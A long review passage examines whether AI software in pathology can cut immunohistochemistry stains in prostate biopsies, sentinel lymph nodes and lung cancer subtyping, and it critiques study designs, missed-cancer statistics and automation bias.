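Chatrian and colleagues' software predicts whether a pathologist would ask for the stain, so that the laboratory can prepare it in advance. At their hospital in Oxford, the pathologist normally looks at the H&E slides, requests the stain, puts the case aside and reviews it again when the stain is ready. Reports took an average of 7 days and 10 hours for cases with a stain and 4 days and 5 hours for the others. An average of two days passed before the pathologist requested the stain.

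A neural network first sorts the tiles of each slide into "ambiguous" and "certain". Clearly benign and clearly cancerous tissue both count as certain, because neither needs a stain. Nearly every slide has a few ambiguous tiles, so a second model built from decision trees uses statistics from the whole slide to decide whether to order a stain.

The software matched the pathologists' decisions on 99% of slides in cross-validation. The team also tested it on another 222 slides, which three pathologists had each judged separately. Its decisions matched theirs on 98%, 76% and 67% of these slides. The pathologists agreed with one another on only 61–64%, so no software could have matched all three closely.

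At one setting, the software would order 60% of the needed stains in advance, along with unnecessary stains for 15% of slides. At another, these figures rise to 90% and 48%. The paper labels the first figure in each pair specificity but uses it as sensitivity in its calculations. The team estimates that ordering in advance saves a pathologist 11 minutes per case, although the steps it lists add up to 10.

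Errors do little harm in this design. If the software fails to order a stain, the pathologist still sees the slide and can request it, so the patient waits longer but can still get a correct diagnosis. However, software that copies pathologists' requests also copies any unnecessary ones.

### Counting requests with and without AI

In *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, Eloy, Marques and colleagues (2023) tested whether pathologists ask for fewer stains when they can see an AI reading. Four general pathologists in Porto read 105 slides that had all received the stain in routine work. They read the slides first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with Paige Prostate, a commercial program that marks suspicious areas and suggests a grade.

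Stain requests fell from 193 to 153 out of 420 readings, or from 46% to 36%. They fell by 17% for benign slides. For slides with cancer they fell by 25%, presumably because pathologists felt more able to diagnose it without confirmation.

Judging by the published rates, wrong diagnoses rose from 21 to 26, and two of the extra five were missed cancers. Chance could easily explain this difference, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

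The design also makes the fall in stain requests hard to interpret. All four pathologists read the slides without AI first, so familiarity with the slides may explain some of the fall. They knew that every slide had already been stained, and in the first round they could open the stain whenever they would have ordered one, so they may have remembered some of the results. Where the four disagreed, two other pathologists who could see both the stain and the software's results decided the diagnosis, so the reference standard partly depended on the software being tested.

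One practical weakness of staining is that the section the laboratory cuts for the stain can miss the fragment with the cancer. This happened with one core in the study, which contained 3.8 mm of cancer. One of the four pathologists called the case only suspicious in both rounds.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* provides more realistic evidence, from routine work at three English centres. It too found that fewer cases needed stains when pathologists used AI.

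### Withholding the stain from slides that look benign

*Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that pathologists report a slide as benign without a stain when they have only a slight suspicion of cancer and the software gives the slide a very low cancer score. This use is riskier because a mistake could leave a cancer undiagnosed.

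The team used a model it had already trained to detect and grade prostate cancer. Each slide's score, between 0 and 1, was the median result from ten copies of the network. The test set was 510 slides from 223 patients. Pathologists had ordered a basal-cell stain for every slide and, with its help, had diagnosed cancer on 250 and benign tissue on 260.

The slides came from laboratories in Norway, France and Switzerland. Only the Norwegian laboratory had also supplied slides for training the model, and those came from other patients. The AUC was 0.980 in Norway, 0.993 in France and 0.951 in Switzerland.

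The table shows what would have happened if pathologists had ordered stains only for slides that scored above the threshold. The row for 0.10 comes from a longer table in the preprint by Blilie and colleagues.

| Threshold | Cancer slides missed, of 250 | Stains saved, Norway (234 slides) | Stains saved, France (112) | Stains saved, Switzerland (164) | Stains saved, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
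| 0.50 | 22 | 55.0% | 58.9% | 39.0% | 51% |
| 0.20 | 12 | 51.3% | 53.6% | 37.2% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 50.9% | 52.7% | 33.5% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 44.4% | 42.0% | 20.7% | 36% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.01 eliminated all 22 misses and still avoided more than a third of the stains. At 0.01, using the software would have avoided stains on 81% of the benign slides in Norway, 71% in France and 52% in Switzerland.

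The published counts imply that 48 of these difficult slides scored between 0.01 and 0.10, and nine of them (19%) contained cancer. A score of 0.01 therefore can't be read as a 1% chance of cancer, and a laboratory has to choose its threshold from results on slides like its own.

The right threshold also depends on the model. The preprint gives results for two models, one built on the foundation model UNI and the other on Virchow2. At a threshold of 0.01, neither missed a cancer, but the UNI model saved only 13% of the stains, and none in France, while the Virchow2 model saved only 19%. At 0.10, the Virchow2 model saved 38% and missed one cancer. A laboratory that replaces its model therefore needs to set the threshold again.

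### The cancers missed at 0.5

Pathologists grade prostate cancer from 1, the least aggressive, to 5. Three of the 22 slides missed at a threshold of 0.5 showed high-grade cancer, and all three came from Norway. One had a single 1 mm area of grade 4 cancer, the only cancer in that biopsy. The other two came from one patient with grade 5 cancer.

All three slides had crushed tissue and folds that partly hid the cancer. Two pathologists who saw only the H&E images, without the software's result, still recognised high-grade cancer in each. The software scored these cancers so low that it missed all three even at a threshold of 0.10, which caught 13 of the other 19 misses.

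Crushed tissue causes difficulty for people too, and Magi-Galluzzi lists it among the causes of uncertain diagnoses. The stains still worked in these cases, showing that the basal cells were missing. A stain for PSA, a protein made by prostate cells, confirmed that the cancer had come from the prostate. In the patient with grade 5 cancer, the PSA result also helped rule out a neuroendocrine carcinoma, a different kind of tumour.

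Blilie and colleagues think a pathologist would be very unlikely to miss these cancers, whatever the software reported. That is plausible, since their proposal applies only when the pathologist's own suspicion is low. But it means that the pathologist, rather than the software, protects against missed cancers when tissue is damaged. The team plans to add a method for flagging slides that the model cannot judge reliably.

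Of the other misses, one was probably a ductal adenocarcinoma, a rare type that the developers had not specifically trained the model to detect. The remaining 18 showed at most a minimal grade 1 cancer, and some may not have been cancer. Stained slides were available for six of these. After looking at them, the two reviewers would have diagnosed cancer in two, suspicious glands in three and benign tissue in one.

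The true number of missed cancers at 0.5 may therefore be well below 22. However, the team re-examined only slides where the software and the original report disagreed, so the count leaves out any cancer that both missed.

### What no misses among 250 slides can prove

Finding no misses in 250 cancer slides is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the software misses a proportion *p* of cancer slides like these, and each slide is independent of the others, the chance that it misses none of 250 is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. When *p* is 1.2%, that chance is about 5%.

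The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 250 cancer slides, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. France contributed only 46 cancer slides, so the French result alone is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 6.5%. Blilie and colleagues do not report confidence intervals.

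The calculation assumes independent slides, but many of these came from the same patients. Slides from one patient usually show the same tumour and were processed the same way, so if the software misses cancer on one, it may be more likely to miss it on another. The two grade 5 slides are an example. If the 250 slides came from 125 patients with two each, and the software always got both right or both wrong, the study would contain only 125 independent results and the upper limit would be 2.4%. The paper does not give the number of patients with cancer, so the real upper limit is uncertain.

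The choice of threshold is another weakness. The team tried several values on these slides and does not report choosing 0.01 beforehand. Some threshold will always give no misses, because at zero the laboratory stains every slide. If researchers lower the threshold until the misses disappear, they have a promising setting that still needs testing on other slides.

In principle, the 1.2% limit can still hold after a search of this kind, provided the slides are independent and future slides resemble them. But the search removes the limit's safety margin, and further choices raise the limit. If a laboratory ran the same search with all three of Blilie and colleagues' models and kept the one that saved the most stains, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

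A proper test would fix the model and the threshold, then use both on new patients. It would need about 600 independent cancer slides with no misses to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5%, and about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Whether the stains were needed

Blilie and colleagues argue that many stains serve only to reassure the pathologist. More than half of the stained slides in Norway and France were benign, as were 40% in Switzerland. Pathologists fear missing a cancer, and most aren't responsible for the laboratory's budget, so they have little reason to order fewer stains.

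Chatrian and colleagues provide the best support, having recorded why pathologists wanted each stain and what they diagnosed afterwards. The researchers counted areas of tissue and may have counted the same spot more than once, because the laboratory cut each core at three depths.

| Reason for the stain | Areas | Cancer after staining |
|---|---|---|
| Long stretch of cancer with an unusual appearance | 44 | 42 (95%) |
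| Short stretch of convincing cancer | 187 | 168 (90%) |
| A couple of suspicious glands | 67 | 20 (30%) |
| Small glands beside a possible precancerous change | 64 | 6 (9%) |
| Unusual glands that are hard to classify | 100 | 7 (7%) |
| Atypical but probably benign | 144 | 6 (4%) |
| Either inflammation or high-grade cancer | 32 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |

When pathologists thought an area was probably benign, they were right 96% of the time, and the laboratory stained 24 areas for each cancer it found. Blilie and colleagues most want to avoid staining these areas.

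The Swiss results also fit their argument. The software saved the smallest share of stains in Switzerland, where pathologists had ordered them for only 7% of all slides, compared with 20% in Norway and 22% in France. Pathologists who already order few stains probably have fewer unnecessary ones to cut. With only three laboratories, though, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

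In the same table, six of the 144 "probably benign" areas were cancer. A pathologist who skipped the stain for all of them would miss those six, and many doctors would not accept a miss in one case out of 24. Software is worth using only if it can separate the six from the other 138. Blilie and colleagues' results suggest that it can, since none of the 185 slides below their lowest threshold contained cancer.

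Stains also prevent false diagnoses of cancer. Of the 187 short stretches that looked convincingly like cancer on the H&E slide, 19 were not called cancer after staining. Blilie and colleagues' proposal would keep this protection, because slides with a high score still get the stain. The pathologists in Eloy and colleagues' study lost some of this protection when they requested fewer stains for slides with cancer.

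Staining fewer slides would save little money. Chatrian and colleagues assume a cost of £11 per stained slide. In Blilie and colleagues' mix of cases, a threshold of 0.01 would avoid about 363 stains out of every 1,000, saving roughly £4,000. If the true miss rate were 1.2%, the laboratory would miss cancer on about six slides. Most of these cancers would probably be small and low-grade, and another slide from the same patient might reveal some of them, but saving £4,000 is still a weak reason to accept that risk.

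Saving time is a better reason, but the share of stains saved overstates this benefit. A patient gets an earlier report only if none of his slides needs a stain. Blilie and colleagues count slides, so their figures do not show how many patients would have avoided the wait. The stained cases in Oxford were also harder to diagnose, which explains part of the three-day difference.

A laboratory that withholds stains also loses its usual way of finding mistakes, which is again the problem of partial verification. Blilie and colleagues suggest that pathologists first order stains as usual and compare the results with the software's advice. Later, the laboratory could still stain a random sample of the slides the software clears. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 such slides from different patients, all benign, to show that fewer than 1% of the cleared slides contain cancer.

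## Prostate biopsies and lymph nodes: AI and staining in live practice

Most of the savings in the previous section are estimates from archived slides. Three studies have since counted the stains that pathologists ordered for real patients, with and without AI, and staining fell in all three. It is harder to establish whether more cancers were missed, because that depends on which slides each laboratory continued to stain.

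### Two trials with one safety rule

University Medical Centre Utrecht in the Netherlands ran the CONFIDENT trials, one on prostate biopsies (CONFIDENT-P) and one on lymph nodes from breast cancer patients (CONFIDENT-B). The laboratory switched between working with and without AI every week or two. Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues explain in *CONFIDENT-trial protocol* that switching from case to case would have been impractical. The trials were therefore not properly randomised, and the pathologists always knew which arm they were in.

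In both trials, a safety rule required the laboratory to stain any H&E slide on which a pathologist using AI saw no tumour. Pathologists could also request a stain whenever they were in doubt, so only slides with obvious cancer went without one. AI could therefore avoid the need for a stain only by helping the pathologist recognise a cancer. By contrast, Blilie and colleagues propose omitting the stain for prostate biopsies when the AI score is very low.

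CONFIDENT-P included 82 patients, of whom 64 had cancer. Flach and colleagues measured the relative risk of IHC use per detected cancer, which is the share of cancers that needed a stain in the AI arm divided by the share in the control arm. The relative risk was 0.55 counting patients (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.72) and 0.41 counting slides (0.29 to 0.52). The trial saved 34 stains, or €1,700 at €50 each. Pathologists spent a median of 139 seconds on each H&E slide with AI and 112 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

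### What the control arm of CONFIDENT-P did

How much of this saving came from AI depends on how pathologists used stains in the control arm, and the trial's protocol is inconsistent about that. According to its abstract, the laboratory would stain control cases only if the pathologist saw no tumour or was in doubt, but according to its methods section, the laboratory routinely stains all prostate cases.

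The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023), repeats the second version. But it also states that obvious cancers are not stained, and predicts more of these unstained cases in the AI arm than in the control arm, which suggests that some control cases would go unstained too. The published results describe control pathologists as reading both H&E and IHC slides, which fits routine staining better.

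If the laboratory stained every control case, a relative risk of 0.41 means that 41% of the cancer slides in the AI arm had a stain. In that case, pathologists in the AI arm differed from those in the control arm both in having the software and in no longer receiving a stain for cancers that were obvious without one. A laboratory can make the second change without buying software.

The protocol gives a rough idea of how much the second change, staining on request, might achieve alone. To set the trial's size, the team assumed that pathologists without AI could detect 50% of tumours without IHC. If that was right, staining on request would have produced a relative risk of about 0.50 without AI, between the trial's two results. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the new staining policy. The 50% was a cautious planning figure, though, so the software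 may still have reduced staining.

If control pathologists instead ordered stains only for negative and doubtful slides, the comparison is much fairer, and the reduction is good evidence for AI. A hospital that already stains on request would need to know which account is correct before expecting a similar reduction. Paige, which makes the software, was one of the trial's two funders.

### Sentinel nodes and the deposits that pathologists miss

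A sentinel node is the first lymph node to receive fluid draining from a tumour. Breast cancer cells that spread through the lymph usually reach this node first, so surgeons often remove it and pathologists check it for metastases.

Large deposits are easy to see, but the smallest are single cells or tiny clusters, which a pathologist can miss among the huge number of immune cells in a lymph node section or mistake for the node's own larger cells. If the H&E sections look clear, the pathologist examines the node again with an antibody such as CAM5.2, which binds to keratins, proteins that breast cancer cells contain and most lymph node cells lack. UMC Utrecht puts the cost at about €25 per section, with at least five sections per node.

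In CONFIDENT-B, pathologists examined 100 specimens with Visiopharm's software, which outlines suspicious areas in red, orange or yellow, and 90 specimens without it. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (2024) reports an adjusted relative risk of 0.680 (0.347 to 0.878) for IHC use with the software, and a saving of about €3,000. The protocol set the same staining rule for both arms, so this trial isolates the effect of AI better than CONFIDENT-P.

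The "up to 30%" gain in sensitivity is in percentage points and applies to deposits of intermediate size. CancerNetwork's *AI Reduces Cost and Time of Sentinel Lymph Node Detection* (2023) gives the figures from a conference talk. They measure how many deposits pathologists found on the H&E slides, before any immunohistochemical staining.

| Deposit | Usual size | Found without AI | Found with AI |
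|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tumour cells | Up to 0.2 mm | 0% | 27.3% |
| Micrometastasis | 0.2–2 mm | 50% | 80% |
| Macrometastasis | Over 2 mm | 92.3% | 100% |

Only 59 of the 190 specimens contained tumour cells, and these were split between two arms and three size categories, so each percentage is based on few cases. Reading time also fell, from just over six minutes per specimen to less than four.

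The stains remained useful even with AI. When pathologists worked without the software, staining found tumour cells in 21% of the nodes that had looked clear on H&E. With the software, it found them in about 12%. UMC Utrecht announced that the stains showed the AI had done its work correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the 12% figure. Most of the remaining misses were probably isolated tumour cells. A node containing only isolated tumour cells counts as negative in cancer staging, so many of these misses would not have changed treatment.

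The safety rule also limits the saving. About 69% of the specimens contained no tumour, and the laboratory had to stain all of them, so even perfect software could have avoided staining for at most 31 specimens in 100. CancerNetwork mentions a future scenario that saves €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, and the top of that range equals the cost of five €25 sections for every specimen. To save that much, the laboratory would probably have to stop staining nodes that look clear, but staining those nodes is how the trial found the deposits that pathologists had missed.

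UMC Utrecht now uses the software as standard for these nodes, though there may be fewer to examine in future. ecancer's *Sentinel lymph node biopsy may be safely omitted in some patients* (2025) reports a trial in which some women with early breast cancer did not have the procedure. After a median of five years, omitting it had not compromised survival or control of the cancer near the original site.

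### Articulate Pro: fewer stains at three English hospitals

The largest of the three studies is Articulate Pro, which tested Paige Prostate at National Health Service hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them reported with AI. The study introduced the software in four phases:

1. Pathologists worked as usual, without AI (564 cases).
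2. A small pilot let them get used to the software.
3. They completed a report without AI, then saw the software's result before issuing the report (386 cases at two hospitals).
4. They could use the software from the start (604 cases).

The third hospital found phase 3 too time-consuming and stopped after 11 cases. The researchers compared phase 4 with phase 1 to measure the effect on staining.

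| Hospital | Cases with IHC, no AI | Cases with IHC, AI from the start | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 of 303 (39%) | 81 of 336 (24%) | 0.50 (0.35–0.71) |
| B | 35 of 136 (26%) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 0.43 (0.23–0.82) |
| C | 50 of 125 (40%) | 23 of 111 (21%) | 0.33 (0.17–0.62) |

The share of cases with a stain fell by 38% at hospital A, 46% at B and 48% at C. The odds ratios exaggerate these falls because staining was so common. Odds are the number of cases with a stain divided by the number without one, so an odds ratio of 0.33 does not mean that staining fell by two-thirds. These hospitals already stained only some cases, so their results are more relevant than CONFIDENT-P's to other laboratories that do the same.

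However, phase 4 took place months after phase 1, and other things besides the use of AI had changed. At hospital C, only two of the four pathologists in phase 4 had taken part in phase 1. The mix of biopsy methods changed at hospitals A and C. Across all three hospitals, the proportion of men with the most suspicious MRI score rose from 30% to 40%. Tumours that stand out on a scan may also be easier to diagnose under the microscope. The researchers adjusted for the final diagnosis but not for the MRI score or the biopsy method.

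The change in scan scores can explain only a small part of the fall. Even if no man with the top score ever needed a stain, and the staining rate among the other men stayed the same, the overall rate would have dropped from 36% to about 31%, but it actually dropped to 21%. Learning is harder to rule out, because pathologists at two hospitals had spent phase 3 comparing their reports with the software's output, which may have made them surer of their own judgement. A final period without AI would have shown whether staining went back up.

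Paige helped design the study and write the paper, and it employed two of the paper's authors at the time, but it took no part in analysing the data. The company's role is a greater concern for the results on accuracy than for the number of stain requests, because judging whether a diagnosis improved leaves more room for favourable interpretation.

IHC requests fell with AI, but only one of the eight pathologists who answered a survey at the end of the study agreed that AI might reduce them. Reports came out an average of 30 hours sooner at hospital A. The change was not significant at the other two hospitals, although hospital C recorded a similar reduction.

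### Twenty-one changed reports

Phase 3 shows how often the software led pathologists to change a diagnosis they had already made. If the software disagreed with the report in a way that might matter, the pathologist had to order a stain or consult a colleague. This happened in 142 of the 386 cases, and in another 16 the pathologist chose to seek a further check. Pathologists changed only 21 of the 386 reports (5.4%), so most disagreements did not alter the original report.

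Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the cancer's grade. In ten of those, the final grade was neither the pathologist's first choice nor the software's. In one case, the pathologist had chosen grade 2 and the software grade 5, and the final grade was 3. The software mainly prompted a second look in these cases, and a second look can change a grade without AI, because pathologists often disagree about grading. To measure what the software added, the researchers would have needed to send a similar number of randomly chosen cases for a second opinion.

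Hospital staff judged that five of the changes (1.3% of cases) could have affected care.

| First report | Final report | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | Grade 2 | Surveillance became an option; the patient had hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Treatment became more likely than watchful waiting |
| Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Surveillance was no longer an option; the patient had surgery |
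| Benign | Grade 1 cancer | The patient went on active surveillance |
| Benign | Suspicious, not conclusive | A lower threshold for another biopsy if the PSA blood test rose |

*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), a Dutch study of 130 patients at two hospitals, used a similar sequence. In 279 of 283 samples, pathologists kept their first answer on whether cancer was present, and the other four all involved grade 1 tumours. They changed the grade in 30 of the 182 samples with cancer. The pathologist's first reading was the reference standard, so the study cannot show whether these changes were improvements. The pathologists became more confident in their grading, but this does not show that their grades were more accurate.

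### When an AI flag leads to a stain

One of the two benign reports that changed in Articulate Pro involved a tiny group of glands. The pathologist had noticed them, thought they were probably benign, and completed the report on that basis. The software then marked the same spot as suspicious. A combined stain for basal cells (p63) and AMACR supported cancer, and the final diagnosis was grade 1 cancer.

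In this case, the pathologist had already considered ordering the stain, and expected the software to flag the glands and confirm that it was needed. According to the paper's discussion, the pathologist would have ordered the stain anyway if no AI result had been coming, so it would be misleading to count this simply as a cancer that the pathologist missed and AI found. The patient then went on surveillance for a low-grade cancer, and the study did not follow patients long enough to show whether finding it helped him.

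In *Using artificial intelligence to prioritize pathology samples*, Rienda, Vale and colleagues (2024) tested Paige Pan Cancer, software that looks for invasive cancer in many organs, on 62 archived cases in Porto. One was a prostate removed after radiotherapy, for which the original report recorded no cancer. The software flagged a slide from this case, and IHC then showed a focus of cancer about 1 mm across. The laboratory amended its report, but the patient's care did not change.

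The software had placed its marker on benign glands, while the cancer was elsewhere on the slide. Rienda and colleagues suggest that a difference between scanners may have shifted the marker, but they could not establish why the software flagged the slide. A pathologist who looked only at the marked spot might have dismissed the flag as a false alarm. Reviewing and staining the whole section is therefore safer after an unexpected flag.

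According to the study's case list, the software wrongly flagged five of the 62 cases, including two with poorly fixed tissue. The CONFIDENT protocol assumes that AI can only reduce staining. That is reasonable in a laboratory that stains every negative slide anyway, but in one that stains on request, each false flag may lead to an extra stain.

### How expecting a check changes the reader

The pathologist in the Articulate Pro case behaved differently because an AI result was coming. Someone who expects a second check may call a doubtful area benign sooner, knowing that the software will probably flag it if it is cancer. The researchers suggest that some pathologists may instead have read more carefully in phase 3 so that the software would not reveal their mistakes. At hospital A, 9% of phase 3 reports were "suspicious but not conclusive", compared with 6% in phase 1 and 4% in phase 4.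 In either case, a report written just before an AI check differs from the one the same pathologist would write if no AI were available.

Some relaxation by the pathologist can be harmless. Suppose a pathologist working alone misses 20 of 1,000 cancers. If software catches 90% of those, two remain. If the pathologist relies on the software and misses 60, and it still catches 90%, six remain, which is fewer than 20. But if the software catches only half of the 60, because small or damaged areas are difficult for it too, 30 remain, and patients would have been safer with the pathologist working alone.

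Experiments suggest that AI advice helps on average. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review, cites a test in which 18 pathologists read 610 prostate biopsies. Their sensitivity rose from 88.7% unaided to 96.6% with the AI tool Paige Prostate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, also found better performance overall. In that experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. This is a concern for hospitals that introduce AI to help overworked pathologists.

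The Articulate Pro pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function, and all eight who answered the final survey agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. In phase 3, however, the final report differed from the software's result in 11 of the 54 cases that the software had cleared. Nine were suspicious but not conclusive, and two were cancers.

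### Misses that a study cannot count

The software appeared to make far fewer mistakes in phase 4, when pathologists could see its output from the start. At the two hospitals that completed both phases, final reports contradicted the software in 20% of the cases it cleared in phase 3, but in only 2 of 90 (2%) in phase 4. The proportion of benign cases it wrongly flagged fell from 34% to 13%. The hospitals used the same software in both phases without adjusting it.

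The researchers point out that phase 3 had few benign cases and that pathologists apply the "suspicious" category inconsistently. Another possible reason is that the study judged the software against the final report, which the pathologist wrote after seeing the software's output. If a pathologist disregards a few odd glands because the AI result is clear and reports the case as benign, the study counts the software as correct even if the glands were not benign.

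Partial verification makes this worse. Suppose 600 of 1,000 biopsies contain cancer and the software clears 370 biopsies, ten of which are cancerous. The pathologist recognises two of the ten by eye and reports the other eight as benign without a stain. A study that takes the final report as the truth will record two misses among 592 cancers, or 0.3%, when the software missed ten out of 600, or 1.7%. Adding more patients would not correct the error, because the study would still count most of the misses as correct.

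The live studies, and the Porto test, each leave different errors hidden.

| Study | What received a further check | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIDENT-P and CONFIDENT-B, AI arms | Every slide that looked negative, plus doubtful ones | Benign tissue that looked like obvious cancer |
| Articulate Pro, phase 3 | Cases where the software and the first report disagreed in a way that might matter | Mistakes that both made |
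| Articulate Pro, phase 4 | Whatever the pathologist chose to check | Any mistake that the pathologist accepted |
| Porto | A case that the software flagged against the original report | Cancers that both the original report and the software missed |

The CONFIDENT rule protects best against missed cancers, because the stain can reveal them. It does not protect patients from a false diagnosis of cancer. According to the registry entry, the design makes it impossible to calculate specificity or positive predictive value. In Chatrian and colleagues' study, some tissue looked convincingly like cancer until the laboratory stained it. A similar mistake in CONFIDENT-P could go unstained and count as a detected cancer. This would also lower the relative risk, so the error would appear in the results as a reduction in staining.

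### A trial that would count them

A better trial would randomly assign patients to have their biopsies read with or without AI. Pathologists in both arms would order stains only when they wanted them. Once a pathologist had committed to a diagnosis, the laboratory would stain all the remaining slides, including those with obvious cancer. Another pathologist, who knew neither the first diagnosis nor the software's result, would then review each case. The hospital would correct any mistake before the patient's treatment began, but the trial would still count it.

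This would show how many stains AI saves, and how many cancers and false diagnoses go unnoticed as a result. If staining every slide cost too much, the laboratory could stain a random fifth of those the pathologist had left unstained. Each mistake in that sample would represent about five in the whole group. The estimate would be imprecise, but not biased in the software's favour.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than CONFIDENT-P, which had 64 patients with cancer. Suppose pathologists miss 2% of cancers in both arms, and the researchers want to rule out an increase of one percentage point with AI. With the usual one-sided 5% test and 80% power, they would need about 2,400 patients with cancer in each arm. The three English hospitals together handle about 2,600 prostate biopsies a year, and roughly three-quarters of the biopsies in the study contained cancer, so recruitment there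 would take about two and a half years.

The same trial could measure how much pathologists rely on an AI check they expect. In part of the AI arm, researchers would randomly choose which cases get an AI result and tell pathologists the choice before they first report each case unaided. Pathologists would not yet have seen any AI output, so any difference beyond chance in first diagnoses or stain requests between cases with and without a promised result could only come from expecting the check.

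Even complete staining would miss cancers outside the stained sections. Researchers could find some of them by following patients with benign reports through later biopsies and cancer registries, but that would take years, and the hospital might have replaced the software by then.

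## Lung cancer subtypes: when AI abstains or advises on stains

A lung biopsy often clearly shows cancer but leaves its type uncertain. The two most common types are adenocarcinoma, which forms glands or makes mucus, and squamous cell carcinoma, whose cells resemble those of the skin's surface. Two inexpensive stains can usually separate them. This makes lung cancer a good test of the simple rule of accepting the software's confident readings and staining the rest. Two recent systems, TRUECAM and PulmoFoundation, offer versions of this rule.

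### Why the type matters

Bernardi, Bernardi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Lung cancer biopsy* that treatment depends on the cancer's subtype. The chemotherapy drug pemetrexed may not work against squamous cell carcinoma, and bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of blood vessels, can cause life-threatening bleeding in patients with this subtype. Changes in the genes *EGFR* and *ALK*, which can be treated with targeted drugs, occur almost only in adenocarcinomas. About 80% of patients have advanced disease at diagnosis, so a small biopsy is often the only tissue available.

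On an H&E slide, glands with mucus droplets identify an adenocarcinoma, and keratin whorls identify a squamous cell carcinoma. Poorly differentiated tumours have lost these features, but many still make the proteins typical of their subtype. Most lung adenocarcinomas have the protein TTF-1 in their nuclei, and squamous tumours make p40, a short form of the protein p63. *Re‐appraisal of the Diagnostic Value of PAS‐D Staining in TTF‐1‐NEGATIVE NSCLC Subclassification* describes the pair as the widely accepted routine panel.

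| TTF-1 | p40 | Usual diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Adenocarcinoma |
| Negative | Positive | Squamous cell carcinoma |
| Negative | Negative | "Not otherwise specified", which doctors usually treat as adenocarcinoma |
| Positive | Positive | Uncertain |

When both stains are positive, it matters which cells they stain. For TTF-1 and the older marker p63, the WHO advised in 2015 that a tumour is an adenocarcinoma if the same cells contain both proteins, and a mixed, adenosquamous tumour if separate groups of cells each contain one. *TTF-1 and p40 co-expressing non-small cell lung cancer*, a case report, notes that no specific guideline covers the combination of TTF-1 and p40.

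### What the stains correct

Bernardi and colleagues stained 340 lung cancer biopsies in São Paulo for TTF-1, p63 and two other markers. The stains identified the subtype of 54 tumours that had shown no distinguishing features on the H&E slide, and only four tumours stayed unclassified. Smaller studies had similar results. Six of 79 such tumours stayed unclassified in *Characterization of Nonsmall Cell Lung Carcinoma in Limited Biopsy Samples*, and three of 32 in *The Use of P63 Immunohistochemistry for the Identification of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*.

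The new labels also appear mostly right. Doctors later obtained a second specimen from 71 of the São Paulo patients, and it supported the first diagnosis in 68.

Staining also reversed some readings. Of the 290 tumours finally diagnosed as lung adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, pathologists had first read 23 (8%) as definitely or probably the opposite type. Bernardi and colleagues count ten changed diagnoses among the definite readings, where the tumour's appearance had pointed to one specific type. Staining confirmed 165 others, so roughly 6% of the definite readings were wrong. The study could not detect errors in the stains themselves, because it defined lung adenocarcinoma by a positive TTF-1 result.

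A positive p40 stain is strong evidence of squamous cell carcinoma. In *Characterization of Nonsmall Cell Lung Carcinoma in Limited Biopsy Samples*, p40 stained none of 71 adenocarcinomas, while p63 stained 9. *Diagnostic Utility of Immunohistochemistry in Lung Carcinoma Subtyping* also reports a specificity of 100% for p40, with a sensitivity of 93.5%. In the same study, TTF-1 detected 96% of adenocarcinomas, but it detected only 82% in *Clinicopathologic features of KRAS G12C-mutated non-small cell lung carcinomas*, which covers only tumours with that mutation. A negative TTF-1 stain is therefore weak evidence against adenocarcinoma.

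### How TRUECAM filters what it reads

TRUECAM is a set of additions to an existing slide-reading model. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*. The journal version, published in June 2026, adds cases from a Hong Kong hospital and tests on breast, brain and kidney cancers, according to Vanderbilt Health.

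The first addition is meant to detect slides unlike those the model was trained on, such as a bladder cancer slide given to a model trained on only two types of lung cancer. TRUECAM changes the network so that unfamiliar tissue stays far from the training slides in the model's internal representation, then gives each slide an out-of-scope score. This score separated lung cancers from other tumours with an AUC of 0.949 for Inception-v3, an older network, 0.967 for the foundation model UNI and 0.984 for the foundation model CONCH.

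The second addition discards uninformative tiles. Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters with Inception-v3. One came mostly from adenocarcinomas, one mostly from squamous tumours, and the third from both. They dropped the third, which held two-thirds of all tiles, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 2.8% on the main collection and 8.1% on an outside one, while dropping the same number of tiles at random lowered it. A pathologist who examined samples of the ambiguous tissue found inflamed lung, scar-like supporting tissue and dead cells.

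### Conformal prediction, with 19 patients

The third addition is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user chooses how often the set must contain the correct answer. If the set contains both cancer types, TRUECAM abstains and the case goes to a pathologist.

Suppose a hospital has 19 patients whose tumour types it knows, and it wants the model to give a set of possible types that includes the right one for 90% of new patients. For each of the 19, it subtracts the probability the model gave the true type from 1, so lower scores are better. The hospital then picks the 18th smallest score, because 90% of (19 + 1) is 18. If that score is 0.60, the set for a new patient includes every type with a probability of at least 0.40.

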